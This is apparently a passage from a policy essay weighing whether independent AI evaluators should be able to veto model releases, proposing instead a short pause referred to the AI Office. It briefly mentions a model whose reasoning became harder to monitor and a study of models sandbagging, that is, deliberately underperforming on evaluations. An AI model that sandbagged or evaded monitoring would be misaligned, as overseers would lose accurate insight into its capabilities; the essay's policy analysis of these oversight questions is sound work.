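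The argument for a veto is strongest for models whose parameters anyone can download. The Commission can order a developer to take a closed model off its servers, but if it acts ten weeks after an open model's release, it is too late to recall the copies on thousands of private computers.

An important argument against giving evaluators a veto is that it would let private organisations make a public decision. Martino Lena argues that deciding what counts as safe involves value judgements that better science can't settle. For example, OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard. An evaluator can measure how much worse the monitoring has become, but it has no special authority to decide whether the model's benefits justify that loss, and voters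 can't remove it if it decides badly.

The objection that nobody elected the evaluators also applies to the developer's managers, who profit from the release, so it counts against giving either side the final decision. It counts less against letting evaluators settle questions of fact. For example, a developer could agree to use the evaluator's 66% as model F's official score and still decide for itself which safeguards the higher tier requires.

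Evaluators also make mistakes, and if they had a veto, those mistakes could block safe models. Suppose a safe model needs approval from four evaluators, one for each of the Code's named risks, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks the model is 34% (1 − 0.9^4). The real error rate could be higher for some risks. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, vetoes based on the investigators' first verdicts would have blocked every honest model.

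A veto would also increase the pressure on evaluators. If a month's delay costs the developer $100 million, an evaluator with a $500,000 contract would be making a decision worth 200 times its fee. Developers would have more reason to choose lenient evaluators, and might sue strict ones. Some evaluators would object only when they were certain, and might say less about moderate risks than they do now, when a critical report doesn't automatically stop anything. A competitor that had invested in an evaluator would also have more to gain from influencing it.

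A short pause would be better than a veto. An evaluator that found a model had reached a tier the developer's own rules treat as unacceptable could send its report to the AI Office and delay the release for ten business days. The Office would then decide whether to order interim measures, and if it did nothing, the developer could go ahead. This would leave the final decision to a public authority, and a false alarm would delay a launch by two weeks rather than prevent it. With the error rates above, and assuming any objections came at the same time, false alarms would delay the average safe model by about three and a half business days.

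The Office would need enough staff to judge a difficult dispute in two weeks, and it may not have them now. Some developers would object to the delay, but the pause would apply only if an evaluator found that the developer had breached its own limits.

The Code doesn't provide for such a pause, but a signatory could write one into its Framework. Measure 1.2 would then commit the signatory to following it. The signatory could later remove the provision, but it would have to tell the AI Office and explain why.
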